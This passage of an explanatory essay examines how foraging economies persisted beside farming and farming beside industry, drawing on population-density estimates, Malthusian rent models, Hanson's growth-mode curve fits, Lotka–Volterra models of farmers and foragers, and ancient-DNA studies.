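# How older economies survived beside newer ones, from foraging to machines

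## What does it mean for an older economy to survive beside a newer one?

Humans have supported themselves in three main ways. Foragers hunt, fish and gather wild plants. Farmers raise crops and animals. Industry makes goods and services with powered machines. Farming and industry each began while people were already living by an older method, and neither replaced it at once. Farmers and foragers lived as neighbors for thousands of years, in some places into the last century, and when factories appeared in farming countries, farmers kept farming.

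These dates are rough. Foraging was the only economy for more than 300,000 years, according to *Was life better in hunter gatherer times*, a post on the blog Cold Takes about life before agriculture. Farming began around 10,000 BC but didn't supply most of the world's food until about 3000 BC, according to Barbier (2012) in *The Agricultural Transition (from 10,000 BC to 3000 BC)*. The industrial phase started only about 200 years ago, according to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) treats foraging, which he calls "hunting", farming and industry as separate growth modes, meaning ways of producing that each have their own typical long-run growth rate.

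Some economists now ask about a fourth mode, in which machines could do nearly all work and build more machines. Nobody has observed such an economy, so any claim about how people would fare beside it rests on models and on analogy with the earlier cases.

### Four measures of survival

Survival can mean at least four things: the share of a region's output that the older economy still produces, the share of the workforce it employs, the amount of land it holds, or the number of people who live by it. These measures can move in opposite directions.

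An invented region of 10,000 square kilometers has 1,000 inhabitants, all foragers. Farmers settle the river valley, a tenth of the land, and multiply until there are 10,800 of them. The foragers keep the hills. They trade meat and honey for grain and iron tools, the grain helps more of them survive bad seasons, and their number grows to 1,200. If everybody works and a farmer's yearly output is worth twice a forager's, foraging falls from 100 percent of both the workforce and output to 10 percent of the workforce and about 5 percent of output. Yet foragers still occupy 90 percent of the land, and there are a fifth more of them than before the farmers came.

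An economist with only the output figures would conclude that foraging had collapsed in this region, while a census would show that the number of foragers had grown. Neither would be mistaken, but a falling share of output mostly reflects how fast the newer economy grew, and it can fall a long way without anyone in the older economy losing anything. Their number and their land matter far more to the foragers themselves, and land probably matters most because their number depends on it.

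Real foragers trade in much the same way as in the example. Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, describes the Hadza of Tanzania, who swap meat and honey for iron and tobacco. A century of such contact changed their way of life surprisingly little. The Mbuti of central Africa are more closely tied to their neighbors. They work for farmers in exchange for food and speak only the farmers' language. Because of cases like this, even a count of foraging peoples depends on how foraging is defined. In *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues (2019) compared 186 pre-industrial societies and put foragers who got more than half their diet through trade in the same class as gardeners. Under that rule, a people who still forage can drop out of the count if trade comes to supply most of their food.

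### How much land a person needs

Writers on this subject often call a way of producing "land-intensive", and they use the term in two senses. The first is land per person, the area needed to support one person. Its inverse is population density, for which there are figures.

Marlowe collected population densities that outsiders recorded for 340 foraging societies in recent centuries. The median is 0.11 people per square kilometer, or about nine square kilometers for each person, and the densest society reached 3.09. Müller and Diachenko's *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) combined 131 archaeological estimates for early farming populations in Europe and the Near East. In 2023, there were 0.19 hectares of cropland per person, or about 525 people per square kilometer of cropland, according to the UN food agency's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends*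 (FAO, 2025).

| Population | People per km² | Hectares per person | Land in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent foragers, median (Marlowe) | 0.11 | about 900 | whole territory |
| Recent foragers, densest society (Marlowe) | 3.09 | 32 | whole territory |
| Farmers in southeastern Europe, 6500–4500 BC (Müller and Diachenko) | 0.5, rising to 1.0–1.3 | 200, falling to about 80 | farming regions with their emptier surroundings |
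| Farmers in the Near East, 6500 BC (Müller and Diachenko) | 5.5 | 18 | farming regions with their emptier surroundings |
| World in 2023 (FAO) | about 525 | 0.19 | cropland only |
| World in 2023 (FAO) | about 175 | about 0.6 | cropland and pasture |

The orders of magnitude are sound, I-beam solid compared with the individual entries, which are not.

 

Estimates of forager density depend heavily on which land is counted. For southern Scandinavia at the end of the Ice Age, *Demographic estimates from the Palaeolithic–Mesolithic boundary in Scandinavia* gives 0.09 to 0.28 people per square kilometer within the foragers' home ranges, but 0.002 to 0.006 when the empty country between the ranges is included. Müller and Diachenko use 0.002 for Europe's foragers. By that figure, their early farmers would have lived hundreds of times as densely as foragers, but much of the gap comes from counting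 empty land. Marlowe's median seems a fairer guide, and by that measure the first farmers of southeastern Europe lived perhaps five to twelve times as densely as foragers. The Near Eastern figure is shakier, because Müller and Diachenko scaled that whole series to one district that they picked at random to demonstrate their method. There are also lower estimates for Europe. For the LBK, the first farming culture of central Europe, *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* uses about 0.6 people per square kilometer, a figure from *Estimations of Population Density for Selected Periods* (Zimmermann, Hilpert and Wendt 2009). The 2009 paper's results for societies without states are always lower than the conventional ones.

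Zhu (2021) and three colleagues built a computer model of foragers living off the world's vegetation and animals. Under today's climate, the modeled population settles at 17 million. Earlier estimates for the world before farming range from 1 million to 20 million, and the model's figure is near the top partly because its foragers have the tools of recent foragers, which are better than earlier ones. Over the 130 million square kilometers of land in FAO's totals, 17 million people is 0.13 per square kilometer. Today's population of eight billion is about 60 per square kilometer, nearly 500 times as many.

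The amount of land foragers need varies enormously with what they eat. Across 357 locations, Zhu and colleagues found that plant growth explains less than 30 percent of the variation in forager population density. Their model suggests that the length of the growing season helps explain the rest. Where winter or drought leaves no edible plants for months, people must hunt to survive, and the land supports fewer of them because only a small part of the energy in plants reaches the animals. When the simulated people lived only by gathering, the places where they could persist held 9.5 times as many people as when they lived only by hunting. Larger groups also use less land per person. Scientific American's *Hunter-Gatherers Show Human Populations Are Hardwired for Density* summarizes a survey of 339 societies, which found that a doubling of population went with only about 70 percent more land.

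Even so, foraging rarely supports dense populations. Of the 36 foraging societies in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, only seven reached one person per square mile (about 0.4 per square kilometer), and six of those seven relied on fish. The foragers' habitats were not measurably less productive than the farmers'. Farmers lived more densely on land of similar quality, and could do so on poor land too.

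Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimate that the number of people supported by a hectare of arable land rose from 1.9 in 1908 to 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, an industrial product.

### Rent, and the other meaning of land-intensive

Economists sort the inputs to production into land, labor and capital. *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land* (Villoria, 2026) uses the terms rent, wages and interest for what each earns. The second meaning of "land-intensive" is that a large part of a sector's income goes to land, which is called a high land share. A city-center office tower uses hardly any land per worker, yet ground rent may take much of what its tenants earn. A forager needs nine square kilometers of land but may pay no rent for it.

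Rent behaves differently from most prices because land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can increase. When more people want bread, bakers can bake more, but when more people want land in a valley, the valley stays the same size and the rent goes up. A newer economy can therefore make it harder for an older one to survive without seizing its land, by bidding up the rent. Landowners gain from the same increase.

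Land also held wages down for most of the farming era. The usual name for the mechanism is Malthusian, after Thomas Robert Malthus, the English cleric who argued in the 18th century, as Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) recounts, that population would always outrun gains in resources per person. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes such an economy as

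Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, T land and L labor. T is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. While the wage is above the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a worker can live, families grow and the number of workers rises. That pushes the wage down until it reaches subsistence, and there population stops growing.

A specific formula shows what better technology does in this setting. Let Y = A T^α L^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds, α is exactly the land share, and the wage is (1−α) A (T/L)^α. Setting the wage equal to subsistence, s, gives the land per person at which population settles:

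T/L = [s / ((1−α) A)]^(1/α)

If α is one half, doubling A cuts land per person to a quarter. Population and the rent on each hectare both quadruple. The wage returns to its original level, so workers who own no land gain nothing lasting from the invention. The economy has become far less land-intensive in the first sense, land per person, but not in the second, because land still takes half of the income.

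Industry broke this pattern because it combines labor mainly with capital, which people can produce more of, and because technology improved faster than population grew. Korinek estimates that the average return to labor rose about 20-fold as a result.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if one can do the other's job. A restaurant that buys a dishwashing machine needs fewer people to wash dishes, and the cheaper such machines get, the less it will pay for washing by hand. Two inputs are complements if they need each other. A delivery firm that buys a second van wants a second driver, so cheaper vans make drivers more valuable.

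Most pairs lie somewhere between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, and when one gets cheaper, firms switch to it so heavily that its share of total spending rises. If it is below 1, they are gross complements, and the cheaper input's share falls while the other's rises.

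Whether an older economy can last beside a newer one depends largely on two things. The first is whether the new economy needs the same land. If it does, and the newcomers can pay more for that land or take it by force, the older economy keeps only what the newcomers cannot use or what its holders can defend. If the new economy needs little land, or different land, the two can grow side by side. The second is whether the new economy makes the older one's workers more or less valuable. Newcomers who buy foragers' honey or farmers' grain raise the value of that work, while newcomers who sell the same goods for less lower it. But an older economy can decline even when its workers become more valuable. Farmhands leave the fields when a factory offers them better pay, just as they do when it ruins their livelihood, though only in the second case are they worse off.

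## Do the growth figures show farming replacing foraging and industry building on farming?

In his paper on growth modes, Hanson tries to work out from a single data series whether each new economy crowded out the old one or worked alongside it. The series is world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and it doesn't record who held land or who worked for whom. Hanson fits a curve to it and infers from the bends that farming mostly substituted for foraging, while industry complemented farming. He repeats this conclusion in a later abstract. The parameters below are from the paper's May 2000 version.

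### One total for the whole world

The series has 54 points, the first at two million BC, and none of them separates foragers from farmers. Economic historians have estimated world product directly only for the last century or two, so one of them, Brad De Long, built the earlier part from population estimates. He assumed a simple link between how fast a poor population grows and how much each person has to live on. Because most people lived near subsistence until recently, the early figures are little more than headcounts, and Hanson states them as the number of people that world product could keep at subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, he replaced De Long's figures with two newer ones: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

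Hanson first tried fitting the data with a sum of exponentials, each with a constant doubling time. In such a sum, a slow exponential that starts large can stay ahead for a long time before a fast one that starts small overtakes it. A sum of four fits the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. But Hanson could not easily match one of the four, which has a doubling time of 58 years, to any form of production. It seems only to make the transition from farming to industry more gradual, since the sum of the other three changes too sharply there.

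So he replaced the sum with a CES function, a formula that combines two inputs with one constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the older mode, y is the newer one, and a is the power, which Hanson fits separately for each transition. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum, and higher values make the transition sharper. The formula first combines foraging and farming, then combines the result with industry. This version omits the mystery mode. Both versions have eight adjustable numbers, but the CES version's squared error is 8.5 percent smaller, a modest gain.

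| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

### How long each transition took

Hanson reports no durations for the transitions, but they follow from the formula. The calculation here is not in his paper. Let the old mode grow at a rate g and the new one at a faster rate h. Differentiating the logarithm of C gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

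growth of C = (1 − w) g + w h, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The economy grows at a weighted average of the two rates, and w is the new mode's weight. The odds, w/(1 − w), equal (y/x)^a. Since y/x grows at the rate h − g, the logarithm of the odds rises by a(h − g) every year. At a weight of 10 percent the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. Getting from one to the other therefore takes

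ln 81 / [a (h − g)] years

The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39. A doubling time of 909 years means growth of 0.076 percent a year, and one of 6.3 years means 11 percent a year. Foraging's growth rate is negligible.

| | Foraging to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% | about 2,400 | about 430 |
| Doublings of the new mode in that time | 2.7 | 68 |
| Approximate dates | 6050 to 3650 BC | 1805 to 2235 |
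| Years it would take with a = 1 | about 5,800 | about 40 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the powers alone. In a plain sum, either transition would take a little over six doublings of the new mode. With the fitted powers, the farming transition takes less than half that many doublings, and the industrial transition takes more than ten times that many.

Hanson calls the industrial transition the smoother one as measured against industry's own pace. In years, it was much faster than the farming transition. It took 430 years, or about seventeen human generations, while the farming transition took 2,400 years, or nearly a hundred generations. The length in years is the better measure of how much time people in the older economy had to adjust, and it depends at least as much on the gap in growth rates as on the power.

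The weight w measures the new mode's influence on the world's growth rate, not the kinds of survival that matter to foragers or farmers. It equals the new mode's share of output only when a = 1, and it never measures that mode's share of workers or land.

### Two meanings of "complement"

Hanson's use of "substitute" and "complement" can mislead readers who know the standard terms. He compares the modes with a plain sum, where a = 1, and calls them substitutes if a is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In growth theory, a plain sum already means perfect substitution, where a unit of one input can always replace a unit of the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − a), which is infinite at a = 1, and inputs are gross complements only when a is below 0. Industry's power of 0.094 gives an elasticity of about 1.1, so farming and industry are weak substitutes in the standard terms.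 Hanson's "complementary" means only that they are less substitutable than in a plain sum.

Farming's power of 2.4 is outside the standard range because it makes the elasticity negative. The power still has a meaning if x and y are what each mode would produce alone. Two equal modes together would then produce 2^(1/2.4), or 1.33, times what either would produce alone, rather than twice as much, because each interferes with the other. This fits farmers and foragers who want the same valley, and it is close to Hanson's explanation that farming and hunting competed for land and labor.

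The same exercise gives implausible results for industry. With a power of 0.094, two equal modes would together yield about 1,600 times what either yields alone. The fitted curves give an even less believable result for 1700, when the industrial mode is less than a quadrillionth the size of the farming mode, yet adding it raises world product by almost half. The low power reflects how gently the growth curve bends after 1700 and doesn't measure how much farms and factories helped each other.

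Hanson offers a plausible explanation for the gentle bend. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial techniques were often applied to farming. But he recognizes that his own dates are evidence against taking this explanation literally. In the CES fit, industry doesn't overtake the older mode until 2020. Farming supplied far less than half of world product by then, so much of the non-farming economy of the 20th century would have to belong to the "old" mode.

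Hanson suggests that the new mode might be something other than factories, perhaps the way networks of specialists create and spread scientific knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World product took around a century to double in 1750, but it later grew at roughly the same pace as the journals. He calls this coincidence weak evidence. If he is right, though, the old mode in the fit includes many mills and railways, and the figure of 0.094 does not describe the relation between farming and industry.

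### Checking the fit against other years

Hanson tested the model by refitting both versions to data only up to 1900 and predicting how much world product would grow by 2000. It actually grew 37-fold in his series. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the crossover to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. The estimated doubling time for industry barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. He concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

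Growth from 2000 to 2019 allows another test. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* described the transition to industry as still under way, with world product slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. With the May 2000 parameters, Hanson's preferred version implies that world product grew about 2.7-fold over the period, and the plain sum implies about 2.4-fold. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, it only doubled. Its series is constructed differently from Hanson's, so measurement may explain part of the gap. Even so, the preferred version has now done worse than the plain sum in both tests, and the fitted power of 0.094 appears only in that version.

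Hanson later described the transitions in a way that is hard to reconcile with the two powers. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted that growth had sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as growth sped up between 1600 and 1900. He cited finds such as a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artifacts typical of much later sites. This 95,000-year speed-up is about forty times as long as the fitted farming transition. If the two transitions were about equally smooth, their powers should be similar, and there would be no contrast between farming as a substitute for foraging and industry as a complement to farming.

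The paper's forecasts are based on the same few transitions. If the next mode speeds up growth as much as an earlier one did, world product would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. One of Hanson's methods dates that change to 1976 or 1996, and another dates it to 2067, 2075 or 2120.

### Separate modes or one long acceleration?

All of this assumes that there were separate modes. In the main rival account, a single process speeds up as it grows, and if that account is right, the powers describe nothing. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the classic version. Using an idea doesn't use it up, so a larger population, which has more ideas, improves technology faster. Better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas. Kremer's model predicts that over most of history, population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

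A more general form of the claim is

growth rate of y = s y^B

where y is population or world product, s is a constant and B is the strength of the feedback. With B = 0 growth is exponential. With any B above 0 growth keeps accelerating, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve is hyperbolic in the strict sense when B = 1, although writers often use the word for any positive B. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population in 1960 and, partly as a joke, dated the infinity to Friday, November 13, 2026. In fact population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and by 2020 the rate had fallen by half, according to Open Philanthropy.

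Kremer's data gave a B of 1.22 for population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated a B of 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by nearly half. In Roodman's model, the effects of random shocks persist, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the timing of later growth by centuries. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions.

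Hanson found that the best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent, far worse than his modes. But a hyperbola needs at most three adjustable numbers, compared with eight in his model, and it can fit a shorter span very well. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits one to world output from year 1 to 1973 and accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation. Any smooth curve that starts flat and ends steep will score highly on data like these.

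Roodman also objects to the theory behind a sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of farming and industry were already growing two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. Hanson partly answers this in his paper by suggesting that a new mode may become possible only once the economy passes some minimum size, density or level of technology. This is reasonable, but the curve he fits has no such threshold.

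The data are the weakest part of both accounts. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series includes estimates that De Long took from Kremer. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas supplied many of the figures, wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

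A small error in one population estimate is enough to reverse the result. Equitable Growth gives world population as 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. By those figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before year 1 and every 1,130 years afterward, so growth appears to have sped up during the farming era. If the true figure for year 1 was 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the same point about errors of that size in a reply to Garfinkel, and he thought the real errors could easily be larger.

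Garfinkel tested for acceleration by estimating B on population data that start in 10,000 BC, adding one date at a time. B was not clearly above 0 until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above 0 for most of the period, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, roughly when farming arrived. Without that interval, acceleration again appeared only around the Industrial Revolution. For the data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, which means plain exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate, so the data can't rule out either account.

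Christiano drew a different conclusion from the weak data. He argued that after throwing out bad data, people should return to the simpler hypothesis, and that one continuous acceleration is simpler than three modes with two jumps. He also pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the records are best. Garfinkel replied that most prominent economic historians see a break around the Industrial Revolution, and that the revolution happened in Britain while China, with something like thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. That is hard to explain with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. Britain's lead could be treated as a random shock, but then much of the explanation depends on chance rather than population.

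The best evidence for a break comes from Roodman's model, which assumes no break. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked how unusual the next figure was. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman concluded that 19th-century growth had probably broken with the past. Growth since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts.

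Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found a break in population growth too. In Yakovenko's analysis, population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BC, tripling about every 3,000 years, and then growth slowly accelerated. Around 1693 the curve switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the change to 1680 to 1690. Yakovenko credits industry and fossil fuels, but the date is early for that, since coal mattered little to world growth before the 19th century. Garfinkel mentions another cause, the potatoes and maize that reached Europe and Asia from the Americas and let farmers plant land that had been too poor for wheat or rice. If those crops account for much of the surge, part of the growth in the world totals that looks like the start of industry came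 from farming more land.

The case for industry as a distinct mode is fairly good, but the growth figures alone give much weaker support for farming as one. There is a decent argument for farming on other grounds, which Christiano accepts even though he doubts most supposed jumps. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. The food they find hardly grows, so total growth jumps once the food they make becomes a large part of the total. But that argument describes a simple sum, which has a power of 1, so it doesn't support a power of 2.4.

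### What one power per transition can show

A fitted power measures how abruptly the world's growth rate changed, relative to the speed of the new mode. Competition between the modes could make the change abrupt, and mutual help could make it gradual, but so could other things. Countries industrialized at different dates, so even if each had switched overnight and its factories had ruined its farmers, the world's growth rate would have changed gradually over a century or two. The fitted power would then have been low, and Hanson would have called industry complementary to farming.

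Farming also began at different times in different regions, which should have made its bend in the growth curve more gradual in the same way. A sharp bend would therefore be striking, but the data probably can't establish one. The fitted transition begins around 6050 BC, within a period (10,000 to 5000 BC) for which Roodman's comparable series has no figures. Barbier dates the same change to 10,000 to 3000 BC, which suggests a longer overlap.

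Hanson's reading may still be right. Farmers and foragers competed for land in many places, and factories needed workers whom better farming could spare. But evidence that farming replaced foraging, or that industry built on farming, has to come from records of land and work, because the growth figures would look almost the same if neither had happened. Once farmers outnumber foragers a hundred to one, the world total hardly changes whether the foragers die, take up farming or keep hunting.

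## How fast did farming take land and people from foraging, and where did foragers last?

Archaeologists know roughly where people still hunted and gathered at different dates. For *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), the ArchaeoGLOBE Project divided the continents other than Antarctica into 146 regions. It then pooled the judgments of 255 archaeologists on how much of each region's land people used for foraging, herding and farming at ten dates from 10,000 years ago to 1850. The project called foraging "widespread" where people practiced it on more than 20 percent of the land, "common" at 1 to 20 percent and "minimal" below 1 percent.

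Forty percent of the regions had no widespread foraging by 8,000 years ago. That share rose to 63 percent by 3,000 years ago and 73 percent by 1850, when about half of the regions had minimal or no foraging.

Farming can't have caused all of the early decline. Ten thousand years ago, foraging occupied less than 1 percent of the land in 18 percent of the regions, some of which had no people. By 6,000 years ago, shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot and later move on, was common in only about one region in seven, and continuous cultivation in twelve regions. Herders also took foragers' land, and by 4,000 years ago herding had spread over much of Eurasia and Africa, in many places before crop farming did.

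Foraging declined in Southwest Asia between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago. In other regions it either shrank gradually from about 4,000 years ago or hardly shrank until after 3,000 years ago. These dates are informed opinion, and they are least reliable for Southeast Asia and for Central and West Africa. Foraging could also stop being classed as "widespread" in a region while foragers kept almost a fifth of the land.

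In 1500, foragers were only 1 percent of the world's people but still occupied a third of the globe, according to Svizzero and Tisdell's *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* (2015). Everyone else therefore lived about fifty times as densely. If the world population was 425 million, the figure Equitable Growth gives for 1500, there was about one forager for every ten square kilometers of foragers' land. That is close to Marlowe's median density for recent foragers, so the estimate seems reasonable. Farming and herding had replaced foraging for almost everyone by 1500, and states and settlers later took much of the land that foragers still held.

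### A model of farmers and foragers in one region

The global figures don't show how long foragers lasted in any one place after farmers arrived. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, estimated this for three regions. They adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete or prey on one another. With H for the number of foragers and F for the number of farmers, the model is

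dH/dt = r_H H (1 − H/K_H) − d_H H F

dF/dt = r_F F (1 − F/K_F) + c d_H H F − d_F H F

The left-hand sides are the yearly changes in the two populations. K_H and K_F are the largest numbers of foragers and farmers that the region can feed. Each population grows at its own rate, r_H or r_F, when it is small, and growth slows to zero as the population approaches its limit. The farmers' rate includes migrants from outside the region.

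The other terms describe contact. Each year, d_H H F foragers disappear because farmers are there. "Disappear" here covers killing, disease, the loss of hunting grounds to fields, and moving away. The number rises with both populations because larger populations meet more often. A share c of the foragers who disappear become farmers. Farmers also suffer losses from contact, at the rate d_F.

Whether foragers can last depends on what happens to a small remnant of them once the region is full of farmers. Crowding among foragers no longer matters at that point, so the remnant grows at the rate r_H and shrinks at the rate d_H K_F. It survives if

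r_H > d_H K_F

By the same reasoning, a few farmers can establish themselves among a full population of foragers if r_F + c d_H K_H is greater than d_F K_H. If both conditions hold, the two populations coexist indefinitely. If only the farmers' condition holds, farmers replace foragers, and if only the foragers' condition holds, farming fails. If neither holds, one population eliminates the other, and which one survives depends on their starting numbers.

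In one set of trials, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues let forager numbers grow by 1.5 percent a year and farmer numbers by 2 percent. The two groups coexisted when d_H was below about 0.01 and d_F was below about 0.02. These thresholds match the conditions above if K_H is 1 and K_F is 1.5, meaning the region can feed one and a half times as many farmers as foragers. If it could feed five times as many farmers as foragers, d_H would have to be below 0.003. Foragers therefore have a harder time surviving when farming feeds more people, even if each farmer does them no more harm.

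Foragers can coexist with farmers and still decline in number. With the same growth rates and limits, both contact losses at 0.005 and no conversion, the foragers settle at 57 percent of their original number.

### Iberia, Kyushu and Denmark

To fit the model, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues used 102 radiocarbon dates from Denmark, 69 from the eastern coast of Iberia and 58 from Kyushu in southern Japan. Each date gives the age of organic remains and was labeled as belonging to foragers or farmers. More dates from a period suggest more people. The researchers ran the model many thousands of times with different parameter values and kept the runs that best reproduced the pattern of dates. They started each run 100 years before the region's earliest farming date, in case the first farmers had left no trace.

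| Region | Mean years until farmers outnumber foragers (95% range) | Mean years until foragers vanish (95% range) | Accepted runs in which foragers vanish within the period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | about 98% |
| Kyushu | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |
| Denmark | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 45% |

In more than half of the accepted Danish runs, foragers outlasted the roughly 800-year period studied. The mean of 735 years presumably covers only the runs in which they vanished, so foragers in the model typically lasted longer than that.

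Farmers took about as long to become the majority in Kyushu as in Denmark, but Kyushu's foragers disappeared about a century after that, while Denmark's took nearly three centuries, if they did at all. In the model fitted to Kyushu, contact with farmers reduced the forager population faster and the farming population grew more slowly, so farmers became the majority largely because foragers were declining. In Iberia and Denmark, the farming population grew faster than early farming populations usually did through births alone, which suggests that more farmers kept arriving.

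The data are thin for a model with this many unknowns, and most of the fitted values have wide ranges. For the three regions, the researchers considered only outcomes in which farming survived, so their results describe how long replacement took where farming succeeded, but not how often it failed. They note that some early attempts in Iberia may have failed without leaving remains that archaeologists have found.

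Still, the change could plausibly have taken a few centuries in a single region. That is far shorter than the 2,400 years in Hanson's fitted curve, probably because farming reached different regions thousands of years apart. Even within Europe, farming stopped just south of Denmark for more than a thousand years before it spread further around 4000 BC.

### Ancestry and way of life

Ancient DNA seems to contradict the finding that Denmark's transition to farming was slow. The genomes of 100 people who lived there over some 7,300 years show an abrupt change in ancestry about 5,900 years ago, when farmers arrived whose ancestors had come from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. Between 10 and 35 percent of the new population's ancestry came from foragers, but mostly from foragers elsewhere in Europe. Denmark's own foragers contributed less than about 10 percent, and only to some of the later farmers.

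The two results can both be right, because the radiocarbon dates indicate how people lived and the DNA indicates who their ancestors were. Foragers could have lived beside farmers for centuries and had few children with them. *The genomic footprints of migration*, a review of ancient-DNA research, similarly warns that migrants leave no genetic trace if they have no children where they settle.

People descended from foragers could live as farmers. One man from Dragsholm in Denmark, who lived around the time farming arrived, had local forager ancestors, but he ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' goods.

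Across Europe as a whole, few foragers seem to have taken up farming. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved, had children and died on a map of Europe. Foragers in the simulation could learn to farm from farmers nearby. The rate of learning that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 ancient Europeans was about 0.1 percent a year, meaning that at the edge of the farming area, one farmer in a thousand converted one forager each year. If all the mixing came instead from farmers and foragers having children together, more than 98 percent of matings would have been within one group.

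Conversion at that rate hardly affected the speed of farming's spread, about one kilometer a year. But at slightly higher learning rates, above 0.3 percent a year, the Anatolian share of European farmers' ancestry fell below half across most of the simulated landscape. The effect accumulates because converts at the edge have children who farm, and some of those children move on to new land and convert or marry more foragers. So migrating farmers can drive almost all of farming's spread even when most of the farmers at the far end descend from local foragers. Finding little change in ancestry therefore doesn't show that people took up farming merely by copying their neighbors.

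In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion of Neolithic farmers*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) compared 67 high-quality genomes from Anatolia to central Europe with simulations of six scenarios to find out when farmers and foragers mixed. In the scenario that fit best, the two groups hardly mixed at first and then mixed more over time in each place. The increase lasted about 1,750 years, although anything from 50 to 3,400 years fits. LaPolice and colleagues' estimated rate also rises, from 0.07 percent a year in the early period to 0.13 percent in the late one, but they regard it as roughly constant.

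Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the first farmers settled on land that suited crops and that foragers may have used little. In their model for central and northern Europe, the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources, and the farming population was about five times as large as the foraging one. This may explain why foragers lasted so long but still disappeared. If each farmer takes a fifth as much from the foragers' food supply as another forager would, a farming population five times as large takes about all of it. This calculation is rough because the population sizes are inferred from genetic variety rather than counted.

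Aoki (2020), in *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic*, worked out when foragers could remain after the edge of the farming area had passed them. Aoki tracked incoming farmers, converted foragers and remaining foragers separately. In the notation used above, one of the necessary conditions is

q + e K_F / r_H < 1

where q is the strength of the farmers' competition and e is the rate at which foragers convert. This closely resembles the survival condition in Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues' model, which can also be written as d_H K_F / r_H < 1. In both, foragers do better if they multiply quickly and worse if the land can feed many farmers. Mass conversion ends foraging as surely as violence does, although the foragers themselves fare very differently.

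In one of Aoki's examples, farming supports 15 times as many people as foraging, but competition and conversion are weak enough for the foragers to keep 81 percent of their former density. Competition from the foragers also slows the farmers' advance by about a sixth. The result requires foragers to compete harder with neighbors who had taken up farming than with the farmers who had moved in, and Aoki leaves open whether they did.

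### Why farming spread although it took more work

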